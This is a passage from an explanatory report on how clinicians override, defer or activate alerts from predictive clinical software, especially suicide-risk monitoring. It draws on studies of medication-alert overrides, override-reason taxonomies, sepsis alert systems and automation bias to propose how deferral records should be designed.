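One short answer can rarely do all of this. An analyst can quickly count thousands of codes, but a doctor on the night shift who sees only a code learns nothing about the plan. A clinician worried mainly about a lawsuit may write a long, guarded paragraph that obscures the plan. Even colleagues who work closely together misread each other's reasons. *Design and Evaluation of an Electronic Override Mechanism for Medication Alerts* (Russ, Chen and colleagues, 2015) reports that pharmacists who review orders often find prescribers' reasons ambiguous.

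### What clinicians enter when software asks why

Clinicians override most medication alerts, often for good reason. *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (Nanji, Seger and colleagues, 2017) covers three years of alerts at a 793-bed teaching hospital. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *73 of medication related ehr alerts are overridden*, physicians overrode 73.3% of the alerts about allergies, drug interactions and duplicate drugs, and about 60% of overrides were appropriate. That share varied widely by type of alert, and only 2.2% of overrides were appropriate when the software suggested a different drug or dose because of a patient's kidney function.

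In *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a systematic review of 23 studies, the share of drug-interaction overrides that were appropriate ranged from 0% to 95%. A figure from medication alerts therefore can't be assumed to hold for suicide-risk deferrals. The studies are more useful for what they show about the reasons for overrides.

Wright and colleagues collected every drug-interaction alert from ten American health-care organisations in 2016. Clinicians overrode 2.8 million of the 3.1 million alerts, or 91%, and gave a coded reason for about 2 million. Each site offered between three and 100 reasons to choose from. Three kinds of reason accounted for 78% of those given: the clinician would monitor the patient or take precautions, the interaction was not clinically significant, or the benefit outweighed the risk.

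Some of the reasons clinicians gave were untrue or irrelevant. In 84,911 cases, the clinician chose a reason that had nothing to do with drug interactions, such as that the patient was not pregnant. Seven of the ten sites offered choices like this, many because they used one list for every type of medication alert. Wright and colleagues suspect that clinicians pick the top item or a random one from a long list to get on with the order.

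A plausible reason can also be untrue. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013) studied clinicians' reasons for overriding alerts at 36 primary care practices in Massachusetts between 2009 and 2011. They set aside the overrides they judged inappropriate, then checked patients' charts to see whether the clinicians had done what they said.

| Stated reason | What the researchers looked for | Share of overrides that met the test |
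|---|---|---|
| Will monitor as recommended | A test ordered within a set period | 43 of 121 (36%) |
| Will adjust dose as recommended | A changed dose, or monitoring and any change it called for | 21 of 35 (60%) |
| Patient has already tolerated the combination | Enough time on the newer drug to make this plausible | 63 of 78 (81%) |

The sample was the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often, so the results may be worse than average. The tests also differed in difficulty, since time passes whether or not anyone acts. Still, statements about the past were much more reliable than promises. This is a good reason to ask a psychiatrist, before a deferral starts, what she has already done, and to treat "will follow up" as incomplete until there is an appointment.

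Software can help clinicians carry out the follow-up they promise. At the sites Wright and colleagues studied, a prescriber who promised extra monitoring usually had to leave the alert and order it separately, and only one site had built the order into some of its alerts. A deferral form should have a button for booking the follow-up appointment, and should copy the date into the record once the appointment is booked.

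When clinicians say an alert was wrong, their reasons deserve attention because they may point to errors that staff can fix. *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from "Inaccurate Warning" Overrides* (2018) covers the intensive care units of a large academic hospital from June to November 2016. Clinicians gave the reason "Inaccurate warning" for 268 of 26,501 overrides (1%), and only 22 of the 493 clinicians who overrode an alert ever used it. Reviewers examined 93 of the 268 overrides and judged 61 appropriate: 40 of 48 for allergy alerts, 21 of 30 for dose alerts, and none of the 15 for drug-interaction alerts.

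The zero depends partly on how the reviewers defined "inappropriate." They applied the term to any override where the interaction could harm the patient, however rarely, while the clinicians may have meant that the danger was too small to matter in a unit that watches patients constantly. The same confusion can arise in suicide-risk monitoring. A clinician who writes "the score is wrong" could mean that the model used another patient's overdose, or that 2.6% overstates this patient's risk. Staff can check the record to see whose overdose it was, but they can't look up whether a probability is right for one person, so the two complaints need separate codes.

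In the intensive care study, nobody had the job of acting on such complaints. Although most of the allergy overrides were justified, staff corrected the patient's allergy list after only one of the 48. The hospital's previous software had offered to delete a wrong allergy as soon as the clinician reported it. If a clinician defers monitoring because the score is based on wrong data, the form should likewise open a correction task and assign it to someone.

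### A shared list of reasons

Health systems use different words for the same override reason, which makes their overrides hard to compare. Boxwala, Correa and colleagues (2024) tried to solve this for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality in *An Initial Taxonomy of Override Reasons for PC CDS Recommendations*. "PC CDS" stands for patient-centered clinical decision support, which includes software that advises patients directly. The team collected reasons from 30 articles and another 150 from six health systems and software companies, then sorted them into six broad categories with narrower ones beneath. The table shows how these categories could apply to suicide-risk monitoring. Its examples and responses are suggestions that no study has tested.

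| Category in the taxonomy | Example in suicide-risk monitoring | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The advice does not apply to the patient | The model counted someone else's overdose, or a colleague assessed the patient this morning | Defer until staff correct the data, or defer only the duplicate outreach |
| The advice came in the wrong context | The alert reached a dermatologist, or appeared before the interview | Send it to the responsible clinician, or show it again later. Do not defer |
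| The recipient disagrees with the evidence | A ward psychiatrist thinks the model works badly for inpatients | Tell the team that runs the model. The objection applies to every inpatient |
| The recipient is worried about the outcome | Calls from strangers frighten a patient who believes people are spying on him | Pause the calls and have someone he knows make contact |
| The advice conflicts with the patient's preferences or values | The patient does not want calls at work | Change the time or method of contact, and discuss an opt-out if she wants one |
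| The advice is not convenient or feasible | The patient has no telephone | Find another way to reach him. Do not defer |

In half of these six cases, the right response is to fix something other than the patient's monitoring. A form that offers only "defer" and "do not defer" would lead clinicians to pause monitoring in all six.

The taxonomy fits suicide risk imperfectly. Boxwala and colleagues list "Defer" and "Snooze" as examples of overrides for lack of time, but a psychiatrist who pauses outreach after an interview is not doing so for lack of time. The taxonomy also has no clear category for her judgement that the patient is safer than the score suggests. An analyst could file it under disagreement with the recommendation, or under the benefits outweighing the risks, where the taxonomy puts "Low risk". No category covers activation, because the taxonomy lists reasons for declining advice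 and a clinician who activates monitoring has received no advice.

The evidence behind the taxonomy also mostly concerns medicines, and its developers relied on interviews and a sorting exercise instead of formal validation. The taxonomy is a reasonable starting point for deferral codes, but a health system will have to write its own activation codes. These could cover new suicidal thoughts or preparations, a serious change in a patient with a sparse record, a high-risk flag that has recently ended, a relative's concern and the patient's own request.

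A year later, the team suggested phrases short enough for a button for all 28 narrower categories, including "Already performed", "Not my role" and "Followup scheduled" (Boxwala, Correa and colleagues, 2025, *Approaches to Standardizing Override Reasons for Patient-Centered Clinical Decision Support*). Some contain a blank that developers fill in before they release the software, so "Awaiting ____" might become "Awaiting psychiatric consult". Each phrase is meant to be specific, brief, suited to its reader and unambiguous.

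### Codes, free text or both

A short coded list is quick to use and easy to count but can be too crude. Free text can hold the detail a colleague needs, if the clinician writes it. According to studies that Wright and colleagues cite, users often type a space or random characters to get past a screen that requires text. They seldom write anything when text is optional. In the hospital described in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2023), free text accounted for 0.6% of overrides.

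Some clinicians who leave the explanation box blank have already written their reason elsewhere. In the Massachusetts practices, clinicians chose "Other" for 98 of 496 overrides and gave no explanation for 80 of those 98. Slight and colleagues found a possible reason in the patient's notes for 70 of the 80. A deferral form should therefore let the psychiatrist link to the interview she has just documented instead of making her describe it again.

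Boxwala and colleagues recommend in their 2025 report that software store each reason as a standard code with more specific wording attached. For example, the code might mean that the recommended action has already been completed, while the screen shows "Suicide-risk interview completed today". Hospitals could then compare codes, and clinicians would still see the specific reason, but analysts would receive only the code. They also consider linking the reason to the relevant entry in the record, but warn that this would be complicated to build and would give clinicians more to do.

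For suicide risk, a code and one or two sentences in the clinician's own words would be better than either alone. Requiring sentences would be impractical for drug-interaction overrides, because the ten organisations in 2016 had about 235,000 a month between them. Deferrals should be much rarer. REACH VET lists about 6,300 patients a month across the whole VHA, so even deferring outreach for all of them would require fewer than 3% as many explanations.

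Models that run at every visit produce many more alerts, so dismissing one should take a single click on a short list of reasons. The list should include "Not enough time", even though lack of time can never justify a deferral. A clinician who is 40 minutes behind will dismiss the alert anyway, and if the true reason is missing, she will choose a false one. Managers would then think she doubted the patient's score, when she actually needed fewer appointments.

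A clinician who defers suicide-risk monitoring because "another clinician is handling this" should have to name that colleague, and the pause should begin only when the colleague accepts. In the drug-interaction data, prescribers sometimes chose "defer to primary physician" or "defer to pharmacist", but Wright and colleagues point out that the software did not necessarily notify that person. Two clinicians could each believe that the other was looking after the patient.

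Written reasons also create a privacy problem. Wright's team collected no free text because their earlier work had found that it often contained confidential health information and sometimes passwords. Reasons for suicide-risk overrides will nearly always be sensitive. The full text belongs in the patient's chart. Analysts should receive the codes, and a few authorised reviewers should read samples of the text to look for faults in the model.

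### Whether having to explain changes the decision

Behavioural researchers use the term "accountable justification" for asking people to write a brief reason for a decision. It is meant to make clinicians choose more carefully because they have to defend the choice. Gellad, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)* that, in earlier studies, accountable justification reduced opioid prescribing and unnecessary antibiotic use, and increased evidence-based prescribing in cancer care.

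The success with antibiotics may not carry over to deferrals. A doctor can avoid the work of justifying an unnecessary antibiotic by not prescribing it, which is what the designers want. A psychiatrist avoiding the same work will leave the monitoring on or close each pop-up as it appears. This would reduce deferrals, including some sensible ones, and patients would get calls that repeat care they have just had. A good test of a required explanation would compare the quality of the deferrals as well as their number.

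The mPROVEN trial is the closest current test of a machine-learning flag combined with written reasons. It runs in 181 primary care practices of UPMC, a health system in Pennsylvania and neighbouring states. Every week a model estimates patients' risk of an opioid overdose over the next three months. The researchers randomly assigned the practices to usual care, an icon that marks high-risk patients, or the icon with pop-ups.

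Some of the pop-ups at UPMC prompt clinicians for a justification when they start a high-risk patient on an opioid, order a high dose, or combine an opioid with a benzodiazepine, a type of sedative. Typing a reason defers that pop-up for three months. If the clinician dismisses it instead, it returns at the next visit where the same situation arises. Either way, the scoring continues, and the icon stays in the chart as long as the patient's risk is high.

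This arrangement does little to encourage careful reasons, because a careless one leads to the same three-month pause. Suicide-risk monitoring could instead base the length of the pause on the evidence, as the seven-day and 30-day limits proposed earlier would.

The main analysis of the trial covers 798 patients, with results due by mid-2027. It will measure whether prescribing becomes safer, since overdoses are too rare for a trial of this size. Clinicians who get the justification pop-ups also get prompts to prescribe naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses, so the overall comparison can't isolate the effect of having to explain, though the separate results for each prescribing practice may help. Even a clear success would be only indirect evidence for suicide-risk monitoring, because the UPMC pop-ups ask clinicians to justify a prescription they are about to write, while clinicians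 who defer monitoring are questioning the model.

Some designers go further and use a hard stop, an alert that the user cannot bypass. According to Wright and colleagues, hard stops are controversial and rare, even for severe drug interactions. The Massachusetts practices had one for life-threatening combinations, which required the prescriber to discontinue the interacting drug before proceeding. A hard stop can make sense when it blocks one specific, dangerous act. But a suicide-risk alert that locked the chart until someone completed an interview would block everything else too, including treatment for a patient who arrives unconscious after an overdose.

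Requiring a reason for a deferral is much less drastic, because a psychiatrist who leaves the form unfinished can still treat her patient, and the monitoring stays on. An unfinished activation form would leave the patient unmonitored, so the software should start monitoring as soon as the clinician has chosen a code and someone to receive the prompts, and let her complete the rest of the form by the end of the day.

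### A minimum record

Suppose the psychiatrist had written only "Low risk, will monitor. Defer 30 days" about the bus driver, and the family doctor had written "Bad feeling about him. Please keep an eye out" about the farmer. Both clinicians had good reasons, but a colleague could not guess them from these entries.

The psychiatrist's note omits the interview, her strongest evidence, and doesn't specify who will do the promised monitoring or how. The family doctor's note omits the tools, the bereavement and the sparse record, and "keep an eye out" doesn't assign anyone a task. The table shows a fuller version of each note, with details invented to complete the two cases.

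| Item | Deferral for the bus driver | Activation for the farmer |
|---|---|---|
| Who and when | Treating psychiatrist, 4 March, 11:40 | Family doctor, 4 March, 16:15 |
| Score seen | 2.6% risk of an attempt within 30 days, threshold 2%, model version 3.1 | 0.2%, threshold 2%, model version 3.1. One visit in the past two years |
| What changes | Pop-ups and outreach pause. Scoring and icon continue | A nurse calls weekly, and after a missed appointment or uncollected prescription |
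| Coded reason | Assessment already done | Serious recent change, sparse record |
| Evidence | "Answered no to every C-SSRS question today. Has gone back to work and is sleeping well." | "Son died in January. Has given away tools he uses daily. Said no when I asked about suicidal thoughts. Keeps a shotgun at home." |
| Interim plan | Safety plan agreed today. Appointment on 25 March | He has agreed that his sister will store the shotgun, starting tonight. Appointment on 18 March |
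| Expiry | 3 April, or sooner if her risk doubles or she goes to the emergency department in a crisis | 3 May, with a review at the appointment on 18 March |
| Who was told | The patient, her family doctor, the outreach team and the psychiatrist's deputy | The patient, who agreed to the calls, and the nurse, who accepted the task |

The software can fill in the clinician's name, the time, the score and the model version, and copy the safety plan and the appointment if they are already in the record. The psychiatrist then has to choose the settings and the code, check the list of people to notify and type two sentences. The family doctor has to write more, which is fair because the record contains so little about the farmer.

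The evidence should consist of things the clinician saw, heard or did. A colleague can check these, for example by asking the bus driver whether she is still sleeping well. The clinician can add an overall rating, but such ratings are weak predictors and a colleague cannot check them. The record should also include bad news, as the farmer's does. If a deferral lists only reassuring facts, the next clinician cannot tell whether the psychiatrist asked about firearms and heard that there were none, or never asked.

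The record should store the score and the model version because both will change. If the clinic replaces its model in June, a reviewer who reruns the patient's data in September may get 4% and not understand why the clinician paused the calls. The record should also keep the model's explanation as it appeared on the screen that day, in a separate field from the clinician's recorded reason. If the software copies the model's list of risk factors into the clinician's text, readers can't tell which thoughts were hers.

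A clinician renewing for another 30 days will also be tempted to copy the old entry, and "answered no to every C-SSRS question today" would then be false. The renewal form should show the old evidence for reference and leave the new field empty.

### When the patient reads the entry

Patients in some health systems can now read their clinicians' notes online. In the 2025 report, Boxwala and colleagues therefore advise designers to expect that patients will see override reasons meant for clinicians, and to avoid wording that judges or insults them. For example, one real reason in their 2024 collection was "Views test with distaste/disgust", and in 2025 they suggest "Patient anticipates discomfort" for the same category.

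A careless phrase in a note about suicide risk can offend a patient and also lead her to say less next time. If she reads that her overdose was "not a serious attempt", for example, she may decide that nobody believed her. The alternative phrases below follow the report's advice, but no one has tested them with patients.

| Instead of | Write | Why |
|---|---|---|
| "Denies suicidal thoughts" | "Said no when I asked about suicidal thoughts" | "Denies" can sound like an accusation of lying |
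| "Refuses outreach" | "Asked us not to phone while she is at work" | A colleague can solve the problem |
| "Attention-seeking" | "Called the clinic four times this week and asked to be seen" | Four calls are a fact, and may be a warning |
| "Not a genuine risk" | "No suicidal thoughts or plans reported today" | It describes one day and does not dismiss the patient |

The neutral versions are also more useful to colleagues, because each contains something they can check or act on. Clinicians can be polite without leaving out hard facts. The farmer's doctor should record the shotgun, and the farmer is less likely to feel betrayed by the entry if she has already talked to him about it.

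Information from relatives needs more care. If the farmer's sister had phoned to say that he was giving away his tools, he might learn about the call from the note. The doctor should ask her whether she minds him knowing that she called. If she does, the doctor can ask him directly how he is managing the farm and record his answer. Relatives may also read the notes if they have the patient's password or permission to use the account. Before writing about a patient's fear of her husband, a psychiatrist should find out whether he can see her notes.

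Boxwala and colleagues tested their suggested phrases by interviewing two informatics specialists, a clinician and a software developer, but no patients. Before a health system adopts a list of reasons, it should show the list to people whom a risk model has flagged and ask how they would feel about finding each phrase in their own record.

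## How the power to override affects clinicians' trust

A psychiatrist who can pause the calls to one patient may come to trust the software more, in the sense that she is more willing to use its scores for her other patients. That trust does not guarantee well-placed reliance, which means following the system when it is right and departing from it when it is wrong.

Nobody can tell from one patient whether a score of 3% was right, so a health system has to judge clinicians' reliance on the scores across many patients. Suppose a clinic gets 100 flags a month, and if staff assessed every flagged patient, they would find suicidal thoughts in ten.

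| Situation | Patients assessed | Patients not assessed | Patients found to have suicidal thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No override, and staff ignore most flags | 20 | 80 | 2 |
| Staff can defer, but choose no better than chance | 60 | 40 | 6 |
| Staff can defer, and choose well | 60 | 40 | 9 |

If staff choose at random whom to defer, the override still triples the number of patients they find, because they take more of the flags seriously. Their judgement helps only if the patients they defer are at lower risk than the ones they assess. The example assumes that clinicians use a system more once they can overrule it, and most of the evidence for that comes from outside suicide prevention.

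### What clinicians say about suicide-risk models

In early 2020, Bentley, Zuromski and colleagues held ten focus groups with 40 staff at Massachusetts General Hospital, 24 of them from psychiatry, for *Implementing Machine Learning Models for Suicide Risk Prediction in Clinical Practice* (2022). They showed the groups a mock-up screen with a patient's risk score and main risk factors, then counted how often each theme came up.

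| Theme | Mentions | Groups out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Wanting to see what contributes to a patient's score | 49 | 10 |
| General interest or trust | 47 | 9 |
| Liability | 39 | 10 |
| Wanting to see how the score changes over time | 34 | 9 |
| General scepticism or anxiety | 33 | 9 |
| The model must first prove accurate or beat clinical judgement | 33 | 8 |
| Alert fatigue | 18 | 7 |
| Using the model together with clinical judgement | 11 | 5 |

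These are counts of remarks, and one doctor could make several. The researchers also invited some participants for their interest in suicide prevention, which may have made the groups more favourable than the hospital as a whole. Even so, interest and scepticism each appeared in nine of the ten groups. A way to overrule the score was not among the frequent themes, so the study is not evidence that clinicians are asking for one. They did want to see changes over time, which would still be possible if a deferral left the scoring on.

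The wish to understand a model's flags was even stronger in a 2020 survey of 139 mental health clinicians. According to Healio's *Features of suicide risk flags detected via machine learning*, over 94% wanted to know which features had caused a flag, and over 88% said that knowing this would influence their treatment. They were more likely to change a decision because of increased suicidal thoughts than because of the patient's age or physical health.

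That is sensible when choosing a treatment, but it can mislead a clinician who is deciding whether to believe the score. A feature can improve a prediction without causing suicide or having any obvious connection with it. For example, a doctor may dismiss an accurate score because melatonin use is at the top of the list, or accept a score that is too high because an old suicide attempt is there.

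The clinicians in the survey also preferred a flagging system that would miss nobody. Lily Brown, who led the survey, warned that such a system would produce so many false positives that clinicians might start ignoring it. More than half of the staff in Bentley's focus groups already thought they got too many automated alerts.

*Clinical implementation of suicide risk prediction models in healthcare* (Yarborough, Stumbo and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 30 clinicians and 10 administrators in three American health systems, two of which had piloted a model. About 60% had a favourable first impression, and only four people saw little or no value in it. Clinicians wanted more training after the model flagged patients they had not worried about and missed others they had expected it to flag. A model could add most to clinicians' knowledge when it surprises them, but that is also when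 they will most want to overrule it.

### A flag that clinicians could ignore

*Implementation of Suicide Risk Estimation Analytics to Support Mental Health Care* (Richards, Yarborough and colleagues, 2022) reports what clinicians did in one of the pilots, at a Kaiser Permanente Washington mental health clinic, between December 2019 and mid-March 2020. The clinic already had a rule that patients who reported frequent thoughts of death or self-harm on a questionnaire should get a C-SSRS interview. The new flag appeared in the clinician's schedule if a patient's predicted risk of a suicide attempt within 90 days was at least 3%, and it meant the patient should get the interview regardless of their questionnaire answers. The model newly flagged 161 of 4,789 encounters.

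| Thoughts of death or self-harm on the questionnaire | Flagged encounters | C-SSRS completed |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 57 | 54 (95%) |
| None or infrequent | 75 | 10 (13%) |
| No answer | 29 | 1 (3%) |

The old rule already required an interview for patients with frequent suicidal thoughts. In the other 104 encounters, only the flag called for an interview, and clinicians completed one in 11 of them. They mostly didn't act on the flag when it identified patients the old rule had missed. The study at the Indian Health Service hospital suggests that this is harmful, because most of the patients there who later attempted suicide had never screened positive.

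It is hard to say how much of this was distrust. Clinicians had to set up their schedules to display the flag, and some may never have seen it. The eight who gave interviews questioned its accuracy, but they also complained about inefficient software and a lack of follow-up. Nobody had to record a decision, so the records did not show whether a clinician had judged the patient safe or overlooked the flag. A deferral button would at least have let clinicians record that judgement.

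At HealthPartners, a health system based mainly in Minnesota, case managers worked from a weekly list of patients in the top 2.5% of risk. They worried about bothering people who stayed on the list week after week, because each contact required another C-SSRS interview. Yarborough and colleagues report that managers then let the case managers decide whether to repeat the interview with someone who had recently completed one. This is close to letting them defer duplicate work, since scoring and outreach continued.

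The managers made another concession, and this one had a drawback. Case managers had struggled to reach people who had never joined their programme, so the managers limited the list to those who had been active in it within the previous two years. The share of completed interviews rose, but the programme reached fewer people. A health system that gives clinicians more control should therefore check which patients lose monitoring as a result, even if staff are happier.

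*Study protocol for a stepped-wedge, randomized controlled trial* (2025) describes a planned, larger trial of the same family of models in behavioural health clinics in three health systems, with suicide attempts as the main outcome. The trial will test the model but not the power to overrule it.

### Experiments with adjustable forecasts

The best evidence that control makes people accept a model comes from *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), published in *Management Science* in 2018. Algorithm aversion is their name for people's reluctance to use a forecasting formula once they know it makes mistakes, even if it makes fewer than they do.

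Participants forecast how real high-school students had ranked on a mathematics test, using nine facts about each student. They could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. More accurate forecasts earned bigger bonuses. The researchers randomly varied how much people could change the model's forecasts if they chose to use it.

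| Changes allowed | Chose the model, first experiment | Chose the model, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 47% |
| Up to 10 percentiles per student | 76% | 71% |
| Up to 5 percentiles per student | Not tested | 71% |
| Up to 2 percentiles per student | Not tested | 68% |
| Any change, to 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% | Not tested |

People needed only a little control over the forecasts to choose the model. Those who could adjust a forecast by only two percentiles chose the model almost as often as those who could adjust it by ten, and they did not use the full two percentiles.

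In a third experiment, with 818 people, some had to use the model's forecasts unchanged in the first round, while others could adjust them. Everyone then learned how large the errors had been and chose a method for the second round. Among those who had been able to adjust the forecasts, 30% chose to use them unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had not been able to. This may be partly because people who couldn't adjust the forecasts had made none of their own, and so had not seen how badly they would have done.

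In the second round, people who relied on their own judgement were wrong by 24.5 percentiles on average, and those who adjusted the model freely by 20.3. The average error was 17.9 for those who could adjust the model by up to ten percentiles and 18.2 for those who used it unchanged, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Participants had picked their own methods, so the comparison is imperfect. But it suggests that limited control helped because people used the model more, not because their adjustments improved it, much as it did for the staff in the invented clinic who deferred patients at random.

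The finding about willingness probably applies to clinics better than the finding about accuracy. The model in these experiments had the same nine facts as the participants, but a psychiatrist may know about a divorce that isn't in the record. Dietvorst and colleagues caution that tight limits may not improve forecasts when people have important information the algorithm lacks.

The participants were also students and online workers guessing test scores for a few dollars. A clinician can't decline to receive alerts, and a deferral changes what happens to a patient, so she may mind a narrow limit on her overrides much more than they did. Still, a hospital that lets clinicians pause pop-ups while the scoring continues may win about as much goodwill as one that lets them switch off the monitoring entirely. This is worth testing because the narrower power is also safer.

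### Confirming, dismissing or pausing a sepsis alert

Clinicians have had similar controls in hospital software for sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to infection damages its own organs. The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University, uses machine learning to identify patients at risk. After an alert, the clinician can confirm that the patient has sepsis, dismiss the alert or pause it until more information is available.

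Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022), in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, interviewed 13 physicians and seven nurses at a 285-bed hospital in 2018 and 2019. All of them preferred TREWS to the sepsis alert it had replaced. One physician recalled that the old alert prompted staff to reorder a blood test every time they opened the chart, even after someone had recorded that the patient did not have sepsis. When an override has no lasting effect, clinicians learn that responding to the alert is pointless, which is worse than having no override at all.

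Few of the 20 clinicians understood how the model worked, and this did not bother them much. They trusted it because they had watched it work, colleagues recommended it, and they could question the people who ran it. The developers had also delayed each alert until there was a sign of organ damage that a doctor could verify.

This differs from what clinicians want from suicide-risk models. It also fits poorly with evidence cited in *Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Schwartz, George and colleagues, 2022) that trust depends on how understandable and accurate a system seems. One explanation is that a doctor can check a sepsis alert against blood tests and the patient's appearance, while a psychiatrist can't check a probability of suicide that way and has only the list of features to judge it by.

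Over two years at five hospitals, clinicians evaluated 89% of 31,591 TREWS alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they evaluated. By contrast, staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of alerts from a sepsis model sold by the records company Epic in 2023, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026). The Epic model reportedly identified 87% of high-risk patients, but only 53% when limited to data from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. Clinicians may therefore have already suspected sepsis in many of the patients it flagged.

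The contrast between TREWS and the Epic model does not prove that letting clinicians pause alerts builds trust. The two systems differed in their data, timing and support, and no hospital has compared TREWS with a version that clinicians could not dismiss or pause. Clinicians would also be less likely to pay the same attention to suicide-risk flags, because most of them are false positives.

Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* reports that mortality was 18.7% lower among sepsis patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among those whose alert went unconfirmed for longer. The 2026 article describes this as a trial that showed reduced mortality, which overstates the evidence because nobody randomly assigned patients to a fast or slow response.

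Patients whose alerts were confirmed quickly may have differed from the rest in several ways. Sepsis is easier to confirm in someone with a high fever and falling blood pressure than in someone with vague symptoms, who may get treatment late with or without an alert. An overwhelmed ward will be slow both to answer alerts and to give antibiotics. The bias could also run in the opposite direction if staff attend to the sickest patients first, making a fast response look less beneficial than it was. The researchers adjusted for many such factors, but only for those they had measured. Even a perfect comparison of fast and slow confirmations would not show whether clinicians were right to dismiss the other alerts.

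### Ignoring the score and obeying it

Clinicians who get too many alerts, most of them false, respond to fewer and fewer. This alert fatigue probably contributed to the 91% override rate for drug-interaction alerts. The opposite failure is automation bias, in which people accept a computer's advice and disregard evidence against it. An override button can make it easier to dismiss alerts, and it may do little to prevent automation bias.

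*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists. Each read 50 mammograms alongside suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility. The researchers had made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
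|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists were free to reject every suggestion, yet even the very experienced ones got most of the ratings wrong when the advice was wrong. The size of the effect is uncertain because real systems may make fewer mistakes than this one, and radiologists may be more careful with real patients. Training may reduce this effect. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) found that more advanced radiology residents were much less susceptible to automation bias, although only 20 residents took part.

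Explanations are a less reliable remedy. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), showing the reasons for an AI system's advice does not consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong advice. The review also reports that people follow advice more readily when it is hard to check, which is a concern for suicide-risk scores because they are hard to check. Showing clinicians the features they ask for may make them more comfortable with a score without helping them notice its errors.

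Doctors can also fail to use good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* (2026) describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases, half of them with a large language model. Their median scores were 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. Later studies cited in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) suggest that doctors may gain more from AI if they are trained to use it.

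Clinicians are poor judges of which mistake they are making. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* (2026), a German interview study, most trainee family doctors said that they remained responsible for decisions, but three recalled cases in which an AI answer had almost influenced them strongly. The physicians who used TREWS also denied that its alerts swayed them.

*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (2026) distinguishes two failures, following wrong advice and failing to act because the software gave no prompt. Both can happen after a high or a low score. The table applies this distinction to suicide risk, and the remedies it lists are untested.

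| | Ignoring the score | Obeying the score |
|---|---|---|
| High score | The clinician closes the alert or defers monitoring without asking the patient anything | She sends a patient to the emergency department although the score was based on another person's overdose |
| Low score | She activates monitoring for nearly everyone, because she thinks the model is useless | She does not ask a grieving farmer about suicide, because no flag appeared |
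| Most likely when | Alerts are frequent and usually false | The decision is serious and the score is hard to check |
| Possible remedy | Fewer alerts, each with a clear next step | An independent assessment before she sees the number |

In a busy clinic, the greater danger seems to be that clinicians will ignore routine flags, since clinicians at Kaiser Permanente Washington acted on so few. Doctors are more likely to obey a flag when deciding whether to send someone home. Many staff in Bentley's focus groups feared legal blame if they did not hospitalise a high-scoring patient who then attempted suicide.

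The first forecasting experiment gives some support for the independent assessment. People who saw the model's forecast before making their own differed from it by about 8 percentiles, compared with 19 for people who hadn't seen it. Seeing it helped them because the model was better at forecasting than they were. But a psychiatrist's interview is most useful when it adds information to the score. The software could first ask her only to assess the patient and record her findings, then show her the exact score before she decides on a deferral.

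### Does a required reason feel like policing?

No known study has asked clinicians how they feel about having to explain why they deferred suicide-risk monitoring. Clinicians in eight of Bentley's ten focus groups discussed the need for standard procedures for responding to the model and documenting that response. They may welcome a short form that makes clear what to write.

Other clinicians would have reason to be suspicious. Several clinicians who used TREWS worried that regulators might use such systems to standardise care even when the clinician disagreed, which could lead to overtreatment. Richards and colleagues warn that suicide-risk models should not reinforce a "culture of blame". The doctors who postponed kidney alerts may have done so partly to avoid giving a reason.

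Whether clinicians feel policed by the requirement to explain overrides probably depends on how their explanations are used. If a psychiatrist reports that the model has counted someone else's overdose as her patient's, and a colleague corrects the record, she won't get the same alert next month. If her explanations are only used to rank clinicians by how often they override, she will learn to write whatever looks safest. Asking for reasons only when clinicians disagree with the model also encourages them to go along with it, because agreeing takes less work. A health system could reduce that pressure by occasionally asking clinicians why they followed a flag.

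Letting clinicians change the rules also helps. The case managers at HealthPartners objected to repeated interviews and got more discretion. At the TREWS hospital, clinicians could adjust the alerts' sensitivity to suit their patients and use a button to send questions to the developers.

### What clinicians learn from their overrides

Clinicians who used TREWS said that if they had dismissed an alert and the patient turned out to have sepsis, they might act on later alerts before symptoms appeared. Clinicians rarely get such clear feedback in suicide prevention. One interviewee at Kaiser Permanente Washington believed the suicide-risk model's benefits outweighed its risks, but had not heard even an anecdote about outreach saving a life.

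Feedback about suicide attempts can easily teach the wrong lesson. Suppose a psychiatrist defers monitoring for 20 patients, each with a 3% risk of an attempt within 90 days, and chooses them no better than chance. The probability that none of them attempts suicide is

0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54

A clinician with no skill at judging suicide risk still has a better than even chance that none of the patients whose monitoring she defers will attempt suicide. If one does, she may never defer monitoring again, even though her judgement may have been no worse than a colleague's.

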